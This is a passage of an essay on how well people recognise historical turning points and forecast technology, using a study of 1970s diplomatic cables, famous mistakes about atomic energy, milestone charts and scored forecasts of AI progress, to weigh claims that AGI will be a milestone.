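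The team also trained a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's ideal chronicler. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978, using all the markings, the subject matter of the text sorted into 500 topics, and the historians' later selections. Then they tested it on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which 168 were historic. The table compares the two methods on the 1979 cables. Its last three rows are calculated from the first three.

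| Cables of 1979 | Score from diplomats' markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Historic cables correctly flagged | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Historic cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

A cable that diplomats flagged was roughly forty times more likely to be historic than the average cable that year. Diplomats flagged only 10.1% of the historic cables, but they flagged just 0.23% of the others. This gives a Bayes factor of 43, which is stronger evidence than a typical clinical trial provides. A flagged cable was still very unlikely to be historic, because only about one cable in 1,900 was, and 98% of the flagged cables never entered the series.

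The model did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, blamed the diplomats' false alarms on "a kind of narcissism of the present" in an interview for Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019). He had noticed how often sports fans say that a game is one for the history books. Both methods still missed most of the 168 historic cables. Only three of their correct flags overlapped, so together they found 41 and missed 127.

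One cable from the 1970s shows why misses are hard to avoid. It was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The department treated it as an unclassified administrative matter, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of any cable the historians selected. It matters to historians now because of what later happened to gay rights, and because they came to see gay rights as part of the history worth telling. An observer in the 1970s could have foreseen its importance only by predicting changes in both the law and historians' interests.

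Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but they reject the idea that nothing can be predicted. The second conclusion deserves more emphasis than the first, because a Bayes factor of 43 shows that the opinions of people at the time can be very useful for estimating a probability.

### How many candidates there are

The study's most useful result for AGI comes from a separate exercise with the cables of all seven years. The team mixed the 1,723 historic cables with different numbers of ordinary ones and measured how well the diplomats' markings picked them out. With one ordinary cable for every historic one, F1 was 0.86. It fell to 0.33 with fifty ordinary cables for each historic one, to 0.24 with a hundred, and to 0.05 at the true ratio of 1,132. (Calling every cable historic would give an F1 of 0.67 in the evenly mixed pile and less than 0.002 in the full one.)

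The markings stayed the same, and only the number of ordinary cables that could be wrongly flagged changed. The flag from the 1979 table catches 10.1% of historic cables and wrongly catches 0.23% of the rest. At those rates, 98% of the flagged cables would be historic in an evenly mixed pile. The share would be 46% with fifty ordinary cables to each historic one and 30% with a hundred. In the real pile of 1979, it was 2.2%.

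To judge how well people recognise turning points, we first need to know how many candidates they are choosing among. A simple web search by the team found more than a hundred uses of the phrase "historic moment" a month. If historians eventually agree that one of these a year was historic, there are over a thousand ordinary events for every historic one, a ratio similar to that for the cables. On that view, people should hardly react when they hear AGI called historic.

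But people have singled out human-level AI as a possible turning point for decades, and very few other things have had that kind of attention, among them fusion power, the settlement of other planets, molecular nanotechnology and the defeat of ageing. There might be dozens of such long-standing candidates, but not thousands. If one in fifty of them proved historic, and if technologists' judgements were as informative as diplomats' markings, then a technologist's judgement that a candidate would be historic would raise the probability to close to a half. Both conditions are guesses, and nobody has measured how informative technologists' judgements are.

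A forecaster also risks counting the same evidence twice. AGI is on the short list only because thoughtful people have long taken it seriously. If she uses their opinion to shorten the list, she can't use it again to rank AGI above the other candidates. She needs other evidence for that, such as evidence that the technology is progressing or that the economy would respond to it.

The short list is the right comparison for the claim that AGI, as a kind of technology, would be a milestone. An announcement that a particular model is historic belongs with the thousands of cables, and deserves about as much deference as an urgent one, because companies release many models and describe a good many of them as historic.

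The number of candidates also affects how many false alarms come with avoiding misses. According to Scientific American, the team could tune its model to discard 96% of the cables and keep 80% of the historic ones. At those rates, the 1979 pile would shrink to about 12,900 cables, of which about 134 would be historic. This would greatly help an archivist, who would read about a hundred cables for each historic one instead of about two thousand. It would be much less helpful to a government that had to take expensive action on every flag.

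### What the cables can't settle

The study uses cables as stand-ins for events, which probably makes the diplomats look worse than they were. A long negotiation produced hundreds of cables, and the historians printed only a sample. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the major events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Diplomats evidently knew that a revolution in Iran was important, but they could hardly have known which of their reports on it historians would print.

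The team checked how much this mattered for the model by reading all 200 of the 1979 cables it had flagged. Of the 173 false alarms, 83 were about the same subjects as the correct flags. Counting those 83 as correct raises precision from 13.5% to 55%, and the team calculates the resulting F1 as 0.24, with recall unchanged. The team reports no such count for the diplomats' 753 false alarms, so it is not known how many of those were about events that did prove historic. A better test would group the cables by event first. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) begins to do this by looking for unusual patterns in the volume of traffic in the same archive, although heavy traffic shows only that officials were paying attention.

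The historians' selection is an imperfect measure of significance too. A few people made it, as the sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out to Scientific American, and they may not have read every cable. They were also writing the history of American foreign policy, so a cable about a new computer had little chance of being chosen. The archive also has gaps. It contains no Top Secret documents, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), and for another 410,539 cables the government has released only the markings. The share of secret cables is almost the same among these (5.2%) as among the released cables (5.3%), so they may not differ much from the rest. The missing Top Secret documents are more worrying, because they may cover officials' most consequential business.

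Risi and Sharma raise the question of whether historians agree about what is historic, but leave it open. A recent proposal in the *American Historical Review* might help to answer it. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that historians test their judgement by guessing what is missing from the record, stating their confidence, and checking their guesses when new documents appear. It describes tournaments in which participants predict the contents of documents that the organisers already hold. The proposal concerns later scholars' inferences about the past, not the ability of people at the time to see what mattered, and it reports no results. But the same format would work for the cables. Organisers could give historians a batch from 1979 and ask which ones entered the official series. This would show how far expert readers agree and whether they predict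 the selection better than the markings do.

Diplomats also marked cables for urgency and secrecy, which differ from lasting importance. A report of a kidnapped ambassador needs an answer within the hour even if no historian ever mentions it. The model was trained on selections that historians made decades after 1978, so it had information about later historians' tastes that no observer in 1979 could have had. But it had access only to cables, so it lacked nearly everything that Danto's chronicler would know.

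The most important limit on applying this evidence to AGI is that every event in the archive had already happened, or was happening, when somebody reported it. An official who wrote that the shah had left Iran did not have to estimate whether he would leave. People who now call AGI a milestone are judging something that may not exist for years, so they can be wrong about its arrival as well as its importance. But a diplomat had perhaps an hour to mark a cable, whereas researchers have argued about AI for decades. The cables therefore can't supply a success rate for judgements about AGI, though they do show that opinions at the time can be informative and still mostly wrong.

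### Famous mistakes about technology

People who argue about AI cite individual scientists more often than archives. Their favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The quotation comes from the next day's *Times*, as reprinted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) on the physics blog Backreaction.

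Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read a newspaper report of the speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If an atom of some element absorbs one neutron, splits and releases two neutrons, each of those can split another atom, so the number of splitting atoms doubles at every step. After eighty doublings it exceeds 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Twelve years later, the United States used a bomb that worked by this kind of chain reaction.

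Rutherford was discussing a particular method, in which an accelerator fired protons at atoms, so this is not simply a story of an eminent man dismissing a turning point that an outsider recognised the next day. An atom that was hit might release more energy than the proton had brought, but he was right that on average the method used more energy than it produced. Two days later, *Marsh of Science*, a 56-word report in New Zealand's Evening Star (1933), omitted the qualification and reported him as saying that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine.

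The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy, and played the prospect down because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because any dismissal can then be read as a sign of foresight. And a 1939 biography, quoted in an editors' footnote to Szilard's memoir, has Rutherford saying that we were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale, which is a much broader claim than one about protons.

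Szilard's foresight also looks clearer in hindsight than it could have looked at the time. He took the idea to the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, and neither was enthusiastic. His candidate for the element was beryllium, which can't sustain a chain reaction, because an error in the published mass of helium had misled him. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examined the patent that Szilard filed in 1934. He found that it described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that it relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed it. The idea needed nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered only at the end of 1938. Szilard's years of thought then allowed him to see its meaning faster than others did. Even the scene at the traffic light is uncertain. The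 BBC's *A Point of View* notes that Szilard told the story twice and gave different dates.

Meanwhile a popular newspaper had made the opposite judgement about the same line of research. When Rutherford's laboratory split the atom with its accelerator in 1932, Reynolds's announced "the greatest scientific discovery of the age" and said that limitless energy might transform civilisation, in a report quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Nuclear energy did change the world, but not by way of the accelerator. It is hard to say whether the newspaper was right, because its general claim held up better than Rutherford's but its explanation held up much worse.

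Writers on AI risk also like to cite Enrico Fermi's response, after fission was discovered, to the idea of a chain reaction. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi replied "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a remote possibility, of about 10%. He went on to build the first reactor in 1942. A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 10% was wrong, although people tell the story as an example of a great physicist's error. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected to the word "remote" rather than the number, and a 10% chance of an atomic bomb was an excellent reason to investigate.

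Other well-known cases went wrong in different ways. The astronomer Simon Newcomb was wrong about timing when he argued in print in the autumn of 1903 that practical flight was beyond the means then available. The Wright brothers flew that December. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations spread, but customers are still charged for the electricity they use, so he was wrong about the effects. (Historians disagree about whether he meant fission or fusion.) In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Newspapers around the world reported a possible end to the energy problem, but within months most laboratories that tried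 to repeat the experiment had failed. This mistake was one of recognition, because the breakthrough people celebrated had not occurred.

A sceptic about AGI who cites cold fusion, or a believer who cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, shows little, because famous mistakes are not a representative sample. Suppose that eminent scientists dismiss a thousand proposed inventions and are right about 990 of them. The correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual-motion machines, get little attention, while the ten mistakes become famous. A reader who knows only the famous cases concludes that experts who dismiss an invention are always wrong. Celebrated failures such as cold fusion create the opposite impression, that people who announce a breakthrough are always wrong. To work out precision and recall, we need to know how many calls people made and how many were right, and a collection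 of striking mistakes includes neither number.

The cases prove that a leading authority can be badly wrong about his own field, and that a well-qualified team can announce a breakthrough it hasn't made. They also show that a dismissal often rests on an assumption about method, as Rutherford's did about protons, and such a dismissal should lose its force when the method changes. But they don't show how often experts miss turning points, or how often claims of a turning point are hype. Measuring that would require a sample chosen without knowing how the cases would end.

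### Why milestones seem to crowd into the present

Another way to argue that we live at a turning point is to list the great milestones of the past and observe that they are coming faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecast a singularity in 2045. One of his charts plots fifteen lists of milestones, from the origin of the universe to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the time between milestones shrinking steadily towards the present.

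Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, and he objected to how Kurzweil had used it. Modis had assembled fourteen lists. He writes in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that one consisted of his own guesses and another came without dates, so he supplied them. His knowledge of the other twelve influenced both. One list was a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth, an average of thirteen of the others, and described them all as fifteen independent sources.

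Even independent lists could share a bias, because all their compilers lived at about the same time. Modis (2012) raised this possibility in an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook as a milestone because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was. He thought the pattern could arise simply because we remember recent events better than remote ones.

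A small calculation shows how. Suppose that events of equal importance have always happened at a constant rate of r per year, with no acceleration at all. Suppose also that the chance of a compiler's listing an event falls in proportion to its age, so that after T years it is c/T, where c is a constant. The number of listed events per year, T years ago, is then

r × c / T

and the average gap between them is T/(rc). The gap is proportional to the distance from the present. On Kurzweil's axes this gives a straight line, along which the gaps shrink towards nothing at the date when somebody drew the chart. A compiler in 1900 whose memory worked the same way would have found the milestones converging on 1900.

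Under this assumption, each milestone should be closer to the present than the one before by a factor that is, on average, constant. Modis combined 302 milestones from his lists into 28 clusters, and their dates fit this pattern well. Each cluster is on average about 2.1 times closer than the last, from the big bang, which he put at 15.5 billion years ago, to the cluster around nuclear energy, 50 years before 2000. The Renaissance falls 539 years before 2000, the industrial revolution 223 years and modern physics 100 years.

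The fit doesn't prove that memory explains everything, because real acceleration would produce a similar line. Some of the acceleration surely was real, since far more people were inventing things in 1950 than in 5000 BC. A single set of lists can't separate the two explanations, but lists compiled in different periods could. If memory were the cause, events would cluster shortly before each list was compiled, whereas real acceleration would leave the cluster at the same dates in every list. Until someone makes that comparison, the chart is poor evidence that a turning point is near. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends simply connect arbitrarily selected dots. Other selections can show the opposite trend. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports that the physicist Jonathan Huebner calculated that the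 rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

Modis also used his 28 clusters to forecast new milestones. An exponential trend implied milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change a few years later. A logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, put the next one in 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that the exponential milestones had not appeared, and suggested that the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But he was judging his own forecast, and someone who thinks the smartphone or the large language model is as important as the transistor would judge it differently. Nobody can yet say how important these will seem in 2100.

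His own record shows that knowing about the bias is not enough to correct for it. He wrote in 2012 that the significance of nuclear energy had been clear long before anyone produced it. It was clear to H. G. Wells, who put atomic bombs in a novel written in 1913, but not to the physicists who listened to Szilard in the 1930s. In the same chapter he declared the internet boom over for the time being and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population. By the early 2020s, more than half of the world's people were online.

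## How past forecasts of technology and AI have turned out

Researchers can calculate a success rate by scoring every forecast on a list published before the outcomes were known, but not from famous mistakes alone. A few have scored such lists for technology in general. Since 2022, enough AI forecasts have come due to score some of those too.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reported how a panel of eight experts had rated the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), each expert rated every forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"),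 and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining got the worst marks. A forecast could fail even when most judges thought the innovation had arrived. If six judges thought so and rated it 2, while the other two rated it 3, the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed.

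About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, and no other field did better than 50%. That record offers only limited support for forecasts of AGI, which predict that somebody will build something new. The best-rated predictions were mostly that people would use existing technology more widely and more cheaply, since computers, lasers and communications satellites all existed in 1967.

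Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions on their list. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the foundation Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. His evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the two men would have bet at odds between one to five and five to one. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%. (They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, which makes any such reading uncertain.)

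If they had given every item 90%, their average Brier score would have been

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

Someone with no knowledge who answered 50% every time would have had a better Brier score, 0.25. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right 70 to 80% of the time.

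Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident, but they may still have had more foresight than their contemporaries. If well-informed people in 1967 would have given these innovations a 20% chance on average, then a list of which 45% came true showed unusual foresight, but if they would have said 70%, the list was worse than common opinion. Nobody polled them at the time, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

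### Why long-range forecasts are hard to mark

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the missing comparison as one of several problems. Muehlhauser hoped to learn how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead, and commissioned a new study, but concluded that he could learn very little from the old forecasts. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. They also seldom had much reason to be careful, because even in the most prominent exercises he found no sign that the organisers or their funders had ever checked the forecasts afterwards.

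Many of the predictions were also too vague to score as right or wrong. In 1964 somebody predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beats people at chess would count. If so, the prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, but if not, it may well have failed.

Precise forecasts raise a different problem, because marking them right or wrong ignores how close they came. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. Both forecasts were wrong, but they were close enough that a government relying on either would have done well.

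The largest of these studies, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the wider project, which Carie Mullins, one of the team, carried out for the US Department of Defense. By 2012 she and her colleagues had extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence. They discarded the vaguest forecasts, so the results apply to those that name a definite event and date.

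Six of the eight forecasting methods examined did better than a random guess. Muehlhauser is unconvinced by this research's comparisons with chance, which are difficult to make. Someone guessing whether a president will still be in office next year will be right half the time, because there are two possible answers, but there is no such figure for a forecast like "robots will deliver military supplies by 2010".

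Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, while quantitative methods were better for predicting when. They infer that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, though experts might also have chosen safer events to predict. Forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that technology always takes longer than people expect. However, we can measure an error in timing only once the event has occurred. A prediction of hibernation by 2000 has no measured error yet, and if hibernation ever comes, the prediction will have been much too early. The balance between early and late forecasts therefore probably holds only for technologies that did arrive.

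### Predicting a technology and predicting its effects

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky reports how predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, turned out. He chose them because he wanted people who had thought seriously about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. At his request, the consultancy Arb Research scored the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and recorded whether each prediction was correct, how hard it had been to make, and whether it concerned what technology could do or how it would interact with the economy or culture.

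Asimov got 44% of his predictions right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, counting only those that looked at least 30 years ahead and excluding ambiguous cases. The table divides these predictions by subject. The third column and the last row are calculated from Karnofsky's figures.

| Author | Correct, on what technology could do | Correct, on technology's interaction with the economy or culture | Correct, among predictions rated difficult |
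|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than what would follow from it. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found the same pattern in predictions Americans made in the half-century before the Second World War. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Two studies with different methods and periods reached the same result, so this is one of the better-supported findings in the literature. It suggests that someone with a good record of predicting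 what AI systems will be able to do deserves less trust when predicting how those systems will affect the economy.

Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a sceptic can't claim to be right by default.

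Arb's marking is open to dispute. It did the work in about eight weeks. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time frame of the same author's dated predictions. The scorers already knew the outcomes when they rated how difficult each prediction had been, which tends to make correct predictions look obvious. When Karnofsky posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth twelve years after that prediction, so the mark is defensible only if Heinlein meant ordinary people taking trips.

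Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's measured accuracy can depend on how the predictions are scored. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, citing a list on Wikipedia, claimed that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions, or 86%, had been correct or nearly so. Dan Luu checked the version of the list available when Diamandis wrote and put the figure at 7% in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy*. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, which used the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. They found that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false, and that false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

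Luu also graded other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, and none did well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. Luu thinks the worst forecasters applied one big idea to every subject. Kurzweil's was accelerating growth. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year. According to Luu, the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the gains were shrinking. Kurzweil was also extrapolating a trend, so the success of quantitative methods in the study by Fye and colleagues doesn't justify every extrapolation.

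Luu also found better forecasters, including people at Microsoft and Amazon who knew their subject in detail and had learned from earlier mistakes. But he picked them from memory because they had been right, so he can't show that detailed knowledge was why they succeeded. One of the better forecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, but mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, so his record is weak evidence that he could foresee a turning point.

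Karnofsky concludes that the science-fiction writers did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making casual guesses. He has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he says that even a 50% hit rate would be enough to take that idea seriously. The figures don't quite support this. Asimov was right about several hard questions, such as whether telephones would have screens for reading documents and whether unmanned ships would land on Mars. But a transition as large as the industrial revolution is a different kind of event, and a hit rate on questions like these is a poor guide to how often people foresee one.

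### The early forecasts of AI

Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. (Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.) Both dates passed without any such machine. Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This did happen, but it took 39 years.

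The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was their best-known critic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people rely on bodily and social know-how that can't be written down as explicit rules. He was much closer to the truth than Simon about the next twenty years. He also scorned the chess programs of the time, and one of them beat him in 1967. Today's language models learn their abilities from examples, not from rules written by programmers. Much of Dreyfus's objection, like Rutherford's, concerned a particular method and lost force when engineers adopted another.

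In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that no part of the field had had the impact its founders promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. With 30 possible moves at each turn, a program that looks ten moves ahead must consider about 600 trillion sequences. He was right about the AI of his day. But the British government then cut its support for AI research, so the poor progress that followed in Britain is weak evidence of his foresight. Sarma and colleagues use the term reflexivity for a forecast's effect on its own outcome, and in their example the forecast helped produce the progress it predicted. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, the industry adopted his observation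 as a schedule, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Simon, Minsky, Dreyfus and Lighthill are again a few famous cases. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected a larger sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues.

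Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates that people gave for AGI, but they could not compare accuracy because AGI had not arrived. Their finding therefore does not prove that experts know nothing about when AGI will come, although people often cite it as proof. Experts and laymen might give the same dates because experts have no special insight, or because laymen read what experts say. The research project AI Impacts later examined the same collection of predictions and found that the groups did differ. AGI researchers and futurists gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, while people outside these groups gave later ones. If so, counting both futurists and outsiders as "non-experts" could have hidden the difference, because their early and late dates would offset each other.

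The resemblance to past failures is harder to dismiss. If people in every decade have found twenty years a comfortable forecast to make, a new forecast of twenty years is little evidence that AGI will take that long. It would be better evidence if it were based on a reason that earlier forecasters didn't have, such as a measured trend.

### Forecasts that have come due since 2021

Until recently, few AI forecasts had the exact questions and stated probabilities needed to score them. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected the best system to score 12.7%, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers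 can resist deliberate attempts to fool them, expecting 70.4% when the best result was 66.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. The participants were specialists, including AI researchers, and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events in earlier tournaments. When the institute reviewed the questions that had come due by mid-2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

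Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon dioxide capture from the air than actually occurred, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters usually start from the base rate and move away from it reluctantly. This works well for questions about wars and elections, where the situation tends to stay the same, but badly when a quantity is changing fast. For example, the best score on MMLU rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, according to Sarma and colleagues.

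A later expert panel run by the same institute also underestimated AI progress, even after several years of such surprises. For 2026 it forecast a score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and the best system reached 33%. The test's organisers renew its problems, so the forecast and the result may refer to different sets, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

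AI has also moved more slowly than some forecasts predicted. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing month by month how AI might reach superintelligence within about three years. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that events had moved more slowly than the scenario. The grading has limits, because they marked their own work and no single scenario should be expected to match events in every detail. Still, in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, as Sarma and colleagues note.

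Panels of forecasters chosen for their general track record or their expertise have mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise, while *AI 2027*, a scenario from a group known for expecting rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Averaging the two would not reliably correct these errors, because they were predicting different things. The panels were asked about particular tests, and *AI 2027* also covered company revenues and how far AI would speed up AI research.

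Predictions about the effects of technology have gone wrong in a different way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. The software soon did about as well as specialists on some kinds of scan. Yet a decade later hospitals were still short of radiologists, who do a good deal besides reading scans. Hinton was much more accurate about the software's abilities than about its effect on hospitals. This one example doesn't show how common such errors are, but it is what the studies by Wise and Arb would lead us to expect.

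### From short questions to AGI

Strictly speaking, a few forecasts of AGI have resolved, though Sarma and colleagues say that none has. Simon, for example, gave his machines until 1985. But as long as AGI has not arrived, only forecasts that put it too early can fail. A 1990 forecast that it would take until 2100 can't be wrong yet. So we can't tell from the long list of failed predictions whether forecasters in general lean early, lean late or have no bias. The list does show that some confident people were wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts.

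We only have forecasting records on other questions, so we have to ask how useful they are for judging forecasts of AGI. AGI differs in at least two ways from the questions that forecasters have answered well. It may be many years off, and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, though perhaps by less than people think. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is often cited for the finding that experts' accuracy falls to the level of chance about five years ahead. Muehlhauser found in the figures from Tetlock's 2005 book that accuracy declined towards chance less than he had expected, and that few of the forecasts looked more than five years ahead. The tournaments that produced the superforecasters mostly asked about the next one to six months. In 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years.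 Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had shown no advantage over short periods.

This is some of the best evidence that forecasting skill carries over to longer periods. It suggests that people who forecast a subject well over two years may keep some of that skill over twenty. It also suggests judging forecasters by their record on the subject at hand, so for forecasts about AI, a superforecaster's success with elections should count for less than success with AI. But the forecasters and the people who scored their answers knew what a nuclear weapon was, while it may be less clear what counts as AGI.

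Vagueness is probably the greater obstacle. Diamandis and Luu graded the same list of predictions and judged 86% and 7% of them correct, respectively, even though the predictions were about things like computers and life expectancy. A forecaster's score on AGI will also depend on the judge's definition, and more practice with short-term questions will not help with that.

It is also unclear whose record to use. Sarma and colleagues observe that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The 2022 tournament did not settle this, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had come due. The specialists did better on the Olympiad question, where they gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. That would be useful evidence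 if there were many independent questions like it, but the questions about tests in mathematics, general knowledge and programming all depended on the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who expected that improvement would have done well on all of them, so together they count for little more than one question.

The institute also found that the people who had been most accurate in the short run did not differ significantly from the others in their views about the long-run danger from AI. Both the worried and the unworried included accurate forecasters, so the short-run results gave no reason to prefer either view.

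A good record should therefore move us part of the way toward a forecaster's estimate. Suppose that a forecaster with an excellent record on AI tests gives an 80% chance of AGI by some date, and that without her we would have said 20%. If we think there is an even chance that her skill carries over to this question, we should say 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. If we think the chance is one in four, we should say 35%. We should adopt her 80% unchanged only if we are certain that her skill carries over. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the chance that such skill carries over to AGI.

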